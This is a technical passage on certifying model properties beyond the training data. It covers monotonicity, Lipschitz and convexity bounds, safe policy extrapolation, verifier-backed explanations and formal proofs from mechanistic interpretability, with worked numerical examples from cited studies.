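A neural network was trained to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from their college grades and admission test scores. For students with a test score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. The training set had more than 19,000 examples but few in some parts of the range, where the network had probably fitted noise. A GAM without monotonicity constraints also penalized some students for higher grades. Adding the constraints fixed this, and test accuracy went from 94.89% to 94.97%.

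In another experiment, Wang and Gupta predicted credit card defaults. In the data, people who were five or six months behind on their payments defaulted less often than those two or three months behind, but only 122 training examples were at least three months behind. An unconstrained GAM learned this pattern, and using it would have rewarded people for paying later. With all 24 features and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attribute the drop to chance because accuracy on the training data barely changed. The drop is about 70 more errors in roughly 6,000 test cases, and one split of the data isn't enough to tell whether the constraints caused them.

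Sivaraman and colleagues also expect measured accuracy to drop noticeably when the data are biased. Suppose past recruiters marked down older candidates, so their ratings fell after a certain number of years of experience. A model that never penalizes experience will match those ratings less well, and if the test data contain the same bias, the fairer model will look less accurate. The test can't distinguish this from a case where the constraint is wrong, so someone has to decide which it is. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that people could also use their method to impose monotonicity on features that shouldn't have it.

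An advantage of these rules, as Wang and Gupta point out, is that they don't depend on the data distribution. A rule about group averages may hold for this year's applicants and fail for next year's. But a monotone model can also produce unequal averages. Suppose a program scores funding requests from schools and always gives poorer schools 5 points more for the same kind of project:

| | Science project | Art project | Share of science projects | Average score |
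|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer schools | 80 | 40 | 20% | 48 |
| Richer schools | 75 | 35 | 80% | 67 |

The richer schools have a higher average because they submit more of the projects that score well. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this gap using the density ratio that bounded the loss of fidelity earlier. If no kind of project is more than C times as common among richer schools as among poorer ones, and scores are never negative, then the richer schools' average is at most C times the poorer schools' average. Here C is 4, so the limit is 192, far above the actual average of 67.

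In real data on requests from US schools, the constraints reduced richer schools' largest advantage over poorer ones in selection rate from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, with 28 features and no loss of AUC. That reduction could disappear if schools began to submit different kinds of projects, but the model would still favor a poorer school over a richer one with an otherwise identical request.

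## Which other properties can be certified off-distribution?

An analyst can establish several properties, including monotonicity, for inputs nobody has observed. Some properties follow from the model's architecture and hold for every input. Others depend on the trained weights, so the analyst has to prove them for a stated set of inputs, such as all loans up to 200,000. Accuracy also depends on the world, so the analyst cannot establish it by inspecting the model without making an assumption about the world.

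| Property | What a certificate guarantees | How to get one | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Each feature value contributes the same amount in every combination | Build the model as a sum of shape functions | Every input |
| Output bounds | The output stays between two stated numbers | Limit the output by design, or prove the bounds from the weights | Every input, or a chosen box |
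| Lipschitz continuity | The output changes by at most L per unit of distance | Calculate L from the weights | Every input for a loose L, a chosen box for a tighter one |
| Convexity | Between two inputs, the output never rises above the straight line joining their outputs | Restrict the weights, or check each curve of an additive model | Every input, or the range checked |
| Sufficiency of an explanation | The decision stays the same while the named features keep their values | Run a verification program | A region around one input |
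| Accuracy | The output is within a stated error of the truth | Assume something about the world | Wherever the assumption is true |

All of these properties except accuracy depend only on the model, so a useless model can have them. For example, a model that gives every applicant a score of 5 is additive, bounded and convex, and its output never changes.

A model built as a sum needs no four-point test, and its other properties are easier to prove. The simplest way to bound a network's output is to bound each part separately and add the results. Take the function from the previous section,

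f(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 6, and the second subtracts between 0 and 2, so the output must lie between −2 and 6. This is correct but too wide, because the true range is 0 to 4. The lower bound of −2 combines the first term's value at x = 0 with the second term's value at x = 2, and x can't be both. In an additive model, each shape function has its own feature. All the features can take their worst values at once, so adding the separate bounds gives the exact range over a box.

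### Limits on steepness and curvature

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes faster than some fixed rate L:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

If L is 2 and the output is 10 at an input that is a distance of 3 from a new input, the output at the new input can differ from 10 by at most 6, so it lies in [4, 16]. If the output is 15 at a second input, a distance of 1 from the new one, the new output must also lie in [13, 17], which narrows the range to [13, 16]. Unlike monotonicity, a Lipschitz limit gives an upper and a lower bound for every input, but the interval widens with distance. The analyst also has to choose how to measure distance, for example by deciding what difference in income is equivalent to one year in a job.

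Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant L that holds for all inputs. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor that depends on its weights, and ReLU units never stretch it, so the product of the factors is a valid L. This product is often much larger than the smallest valid L. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0, so its smallest valid L is 0. But its first layer copies x into two units, which stretches distances by √2, and its second layer can stretch them by √2 again, so the product is 2.

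Polo-Molina and colleagues note that calculating the smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for simple networks, so no known method is always fast. They also describe a way to use a Lipschitz limit to guarantee monotonicity. If a network's slope in some feature is never below −L, adding L times that feature to the output makes the slope at least zero. But the developer has to choose L before training, which requires knowing how steep the true relationship is.

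Convexity limits how a curve can bend. Suppose a risk score is convex in loan size, with a score of 3 at 30,000 and 7 at 50,000. At 40,000 the score can't be above 5, the midpoint of the straight line between them. Convexity also gives a lower bound beyond the data. A loan of 50,000 is 60% of the way from 80,000 to 30,000, so

7 ≤ 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × f(80,000)

and f(80,000) is at least 13. Monotonicity alone would only have shown that it is at least 7. If the bank also knows that the score rises by at most 0.5 per 1,000 borrowed, the score at 80,000 can't exceed 22.

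A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is convex if all its output weights are non-negative, whatever the signs of its first-layer weights. This is because each unit is convex, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. Convexity is harder to certify in a network that wasn't built this way. Polo-Molina and colleagues suggest that their LipVor method could do so by checking second derivatives, but they know of no general method for trained networks.

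A function of several features can curve upward in each feature separately and still not be convex. For example, x₁² + x₂² − 3x₁x₂ curves upward in both features, but it isn't convex because it equals −1 at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and 0 halfway between them. An additive model has no cross terms like x₁x₂, so it is convex exactly when every shape function is.

### Decisions that past policy never made

An analyst can also assume that real-world outcomes change gradually, within a Lipschitz limit. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2025) uses assumptions of this kind to look for better versions of a risk assessment that US judges see when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The assessment includes a flag for new violent criminal activity, which appears when a score with seven possible values reaches a fixed threshold. The data therefore contain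 no flagged person with a score below the threshold, and lowering it would create combinations of score and flag outside the support of the data.

Suppose the rule flags people who score 4 or more, and 80% of those who score exactly 4 have a good outcome. Assume also that this rate changes by at most 5 percentage points with each additional point above 4.

| Score | Observed success without a flag | Possible success with a flag |
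|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 75–85% |
| 2 | 78% | 70–90% |

If we ignore the drawbacks of a flag, such as more detention, flagging people with 3 points would be an improvement even in the worst case. Flagging people with 2 points might do harm, so a cautious policymaker would leave the rule unchanged for them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues turn this caution into a guarantee. Let V be a rule's true average benefit and W the lowest benefit compatible with the data and the assumption. Their method chooses the rule with the highest W. The data already show how well the old rule works, so its W equals its V, and

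V(old) = W(old) ≤ W(new) ≤ V(new)

If the assumption is true, the new rule therefore can't be worse than the old one. With a limited sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and allows for some sampling error.

Additivity can make the bounds much narrower when there are several features. In their supplemental appendix, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the bounds one feature at a time:

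lower bound = Σⱼ max over past cases x′ of [fⱼ(x′ⱼ) − λ|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|]

Here λ is the steepness limit for each shape function fⱼ. The upper bound replaces the maximum with a minimum and the minus sign in front of λ with a plus. The bounds can use a different past case for each feature, so the new case only has to be close to the data in each feature separately.

For example, suppose past cases cover values of x₁ from 0 to 10 with x₂ = 0, and values of x₂ from 0 to 10 with x₁ = 0. The outcomes at (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10) are 1, 6 and 5, and λ is 1. A new case at (12,10) differs from each of the nearest past cases, (10,0) and (0,10), by a total of 12, so without additivity its outcome could be anywhere from −6 to 17. With additivity, the outcome at (10,10) must be 6 + 5 − 1 = 10. The new case differs from (10,10) only by 2 in x₁, so its outcome lies between 8 and 12.

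The appendix also considers linear models without a steepness limit. With these models, the data either determine a new outcome exactly or, in the conservative version that Ben-Michael and colleagues use, leave it completely open. Their data analyses assume either a steepness limit or an additive form, but not both. The preprint of *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) sets the steepness limits by a rule of thumb. Data from the old rule can't confirm such a limit, because the limit concerns what would happen if people received flags that the old rule never gave them.

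### Explanations that guarantee a decision

A formally sufficient explanation is a set of features of one input that, if kept fixed, guarantee the model's decision stays the same however the other features change within a stated region. For a rejected loan applicant, the explanation might be "income of 25,000 and loan of 50,000", with a proof that changing age and job history by up to 10% can't reverse the rejection. The Anchors method has a similar aim but relies on samples, so it doesn't provide a proof.

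The proof covers every combination in the region, including those missing from the training data. It doesn't cover an applicant with a different income. Enlarging the region makes the guarantee stronger, but the explanation may then need more features.

To prove sufficiency, researchers use a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a stated set leads to an unwanted output or finds one that does. This problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, because ReLU units can compute logical operations. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, then max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND. A network can therefore check whether its inputs satisfy a long list of logical conditions, so determining whether it ever outputs 1 can be as hard as determining whether all the conditions can be satisfied at once. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers are still fast on many networks.

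Fixing every feature is always sufficient, so the challenge is to find a small set. Suppose a model approves anyone who scores at least 0, and an applicant scores 5. Within the region, each feature could lower the score by at most the following amounts:

| | Income | Loan size | Years in job | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the model is additive, these drops add up. Letting loan size, years in job and age vary could lower the score by at most 5, so fixing income is enough. The standard method instead frees one feature at a time and checks whether the decision is still certain. If it frees income first, it uses up all 5 points and has to fix the other three features. The resulting explanation is minimal in the weak sense that none of the three can then vary, but it is three times as long as necessary.

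In a general network, the drops don't add up, and finding the smallest explanation may require checking every possible set of features. With 20 features there are more than a million. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid this for additive models whose shape functions are small networks:

1. For each shape function, start with a lower and an upper limit on its lowest value in the region. Ask the verifier whether the function ever falls below the midpoint, which halves the gap. Repeat until the ranges for the features' drops no longer overlap, then rank the features by drop.
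2. Find the shortest sufficient list of top-ranked features. Ask the verifier whether fixing the top half is enough, then keep halving the remaining possibilities.

The first stage is fast because each query involves a small network with one input, and a computer can process the features in parallel. The second stage queries the whole model, but it needs only about five queries for 30 features, compared with 30 for the standard method. Near ties in the ranking slow the first stage, but Bassan and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the number of steps still grows at most in proportion to the size of the model's description.

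They compared their algorithm with the standard method on three datasets, using two orders for freeing features. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it:

| Dataset | New algorithm | Standard, listed order | Standard, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
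| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm always found the smallest explanation, but it was slower than both alternatives on the home-equity data. On the Credit data, a good ordering let the standard method find explanations that were almost as small.

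Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only 5 to 7 seconds, and the explanations were even shorter, at about three features. But a verifier confirmed only 31% of them on the Credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a shape function, and so can the plotted curve people normally use to read an additive model.

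Monotone networks have the opposite strengths, according to work by Harzli and colleagues that Bassan and colleagues cite. Checking sufficiency is easy, because the analyst only has to run the model with every free feature set to its worst extreme value, but finding the smallest explanation is still hard.

### From a mechanism to a proof

Verifiers can also certify the fidelity of a circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a circuit and the full network into one larger network that receives a single input. They then ask a verifier to prove that

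|circuit's output − network's output| ≤ δ

for every input in small regions around chosen examples. A second type of certificate covers ablation. Researchers usually replace the disabled components' activations with zeros or averages, but this certificate covers every value those components could take on inputs in the region.

In tests on image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could make circuits chosen by sampling stop matching the network. They proved that their own circuits keep matching the network on slightly altered versions of the chosen images, but the proof usually wouldn't cover a new kind of image.

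In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a result that covers every possible input to a small transformer. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible sequences (about 16.8 million), so the researchers could run each model on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. Running every input is a valid proof, but each extra number in the sequence would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

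The researchers found that the models' attention heads gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower number, then copied whatever they attended to. To turn this explanation into a proof, they assumed that any part of the model it left out does as much damage as it could. The resulting bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation usually gives a weak bound.

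One proof uses the fact that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. Other proofs also use the pattern of attention, which saves more computation.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
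| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking only simple sequences takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every sequence, and it lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Gross and colleagues also found that the same proof tended to give a tighter bound for models that matched the explanation more closely, so they suggest using such bounds to grade explanations.

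The algebraic trick complicates that idea because it doubled the guaranteed accuracy without adding to the explanation. The trick helps when two terms share an input. Minimizing the terms separately lets the shared input take a different value in each, as x did in the earlier example, and the trick reduces this error by moving most of the shared variation into one term. A weak bound can therefore result from a loose proof rather than a poor explanation.

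The bounds give equal weight to every sequence. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on about 787,000 sequences, and a new distribution could consist entirely of those. For milder shifts, where no sequence becomes more than twice as common as under equal weights, the density-ratio bound limits the error rate to 9.4%. None of the guarantees covers sequences of five numbers.

Later work used proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks trained on a family of operations that includes modular addition. Its explanation was more complete than earlier ones and led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The method could help when several explanations pass the usual tests, as with the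 XOR network's 45,000 candidates, because each one would also have to support a short proof.

Small errors are the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models. If each layer can multiply an existing error by up to K, then

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 at each layer, the upper limit on the total error is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. Real errors often partly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without showing why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation.

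*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to outline how researchers could generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to describe many layers. The proof approximates each layer as a sum of functions of single features, so interactions between features add to the error. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average.

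Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised that share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by about 20%. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the performance recovered by all the features together, compared with 10% without a penalty. The method gives informative bounds for single layers that process each position separately, but its bounds for whole models are still too loose to be useful.

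### Where verification stops

Verifiers don't yet scale to the largest models, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge. For language models, it is also hard to specify which inputs a proof should cover. A bank can define ranges of incomes and loan sizes with four numbers, but nobody has a formula for "all polite requests for medical advice". A list of synonyms defines a precise set of prompts but misses most ways of rephrasing them. The set of all strings up to a certain length is also precise, but it includes so much nonsense and so many hostile prompts that few useful properties would hold for all of it. A small region around a prompt's internal vectors is easier for a verifier to handle, but most points in it don't correspond to any text. The crosscoder work avoids the problem by aiming for a proof about the training dataset, but such a proof wouldn't cover new prompts.

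Even with faster computers, no proof based only on past data and the model can show that an off-distribution prediction is correct. Past loans of up to 50,000 don't determine whether an applicant would repay 80,000, and neither does anything inside the model. Average outcomes can't be proved this way either. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that without restrictions on how outcomes behave, past data provide no information about actions the old policy never took. The success rate of those actions could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

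Gross and colleagues could prove accuracy because the largest of four numbers has a mathematical definition. A bank has no such definition of who will repay, but it can prove a limit on its model's error under certain assumptions. Suppose a past applicant's outcome was 10, a new applicant is at a distance of 3 from that applicant, and true outcomes change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then the new outcome lies between 4 and 16, and a prediction of 12 is off by at most 8. The bank can confirm that the model predicts 12 by running it, but it can't confirm the limit of 2 without outcomes from the new kind of applicant.
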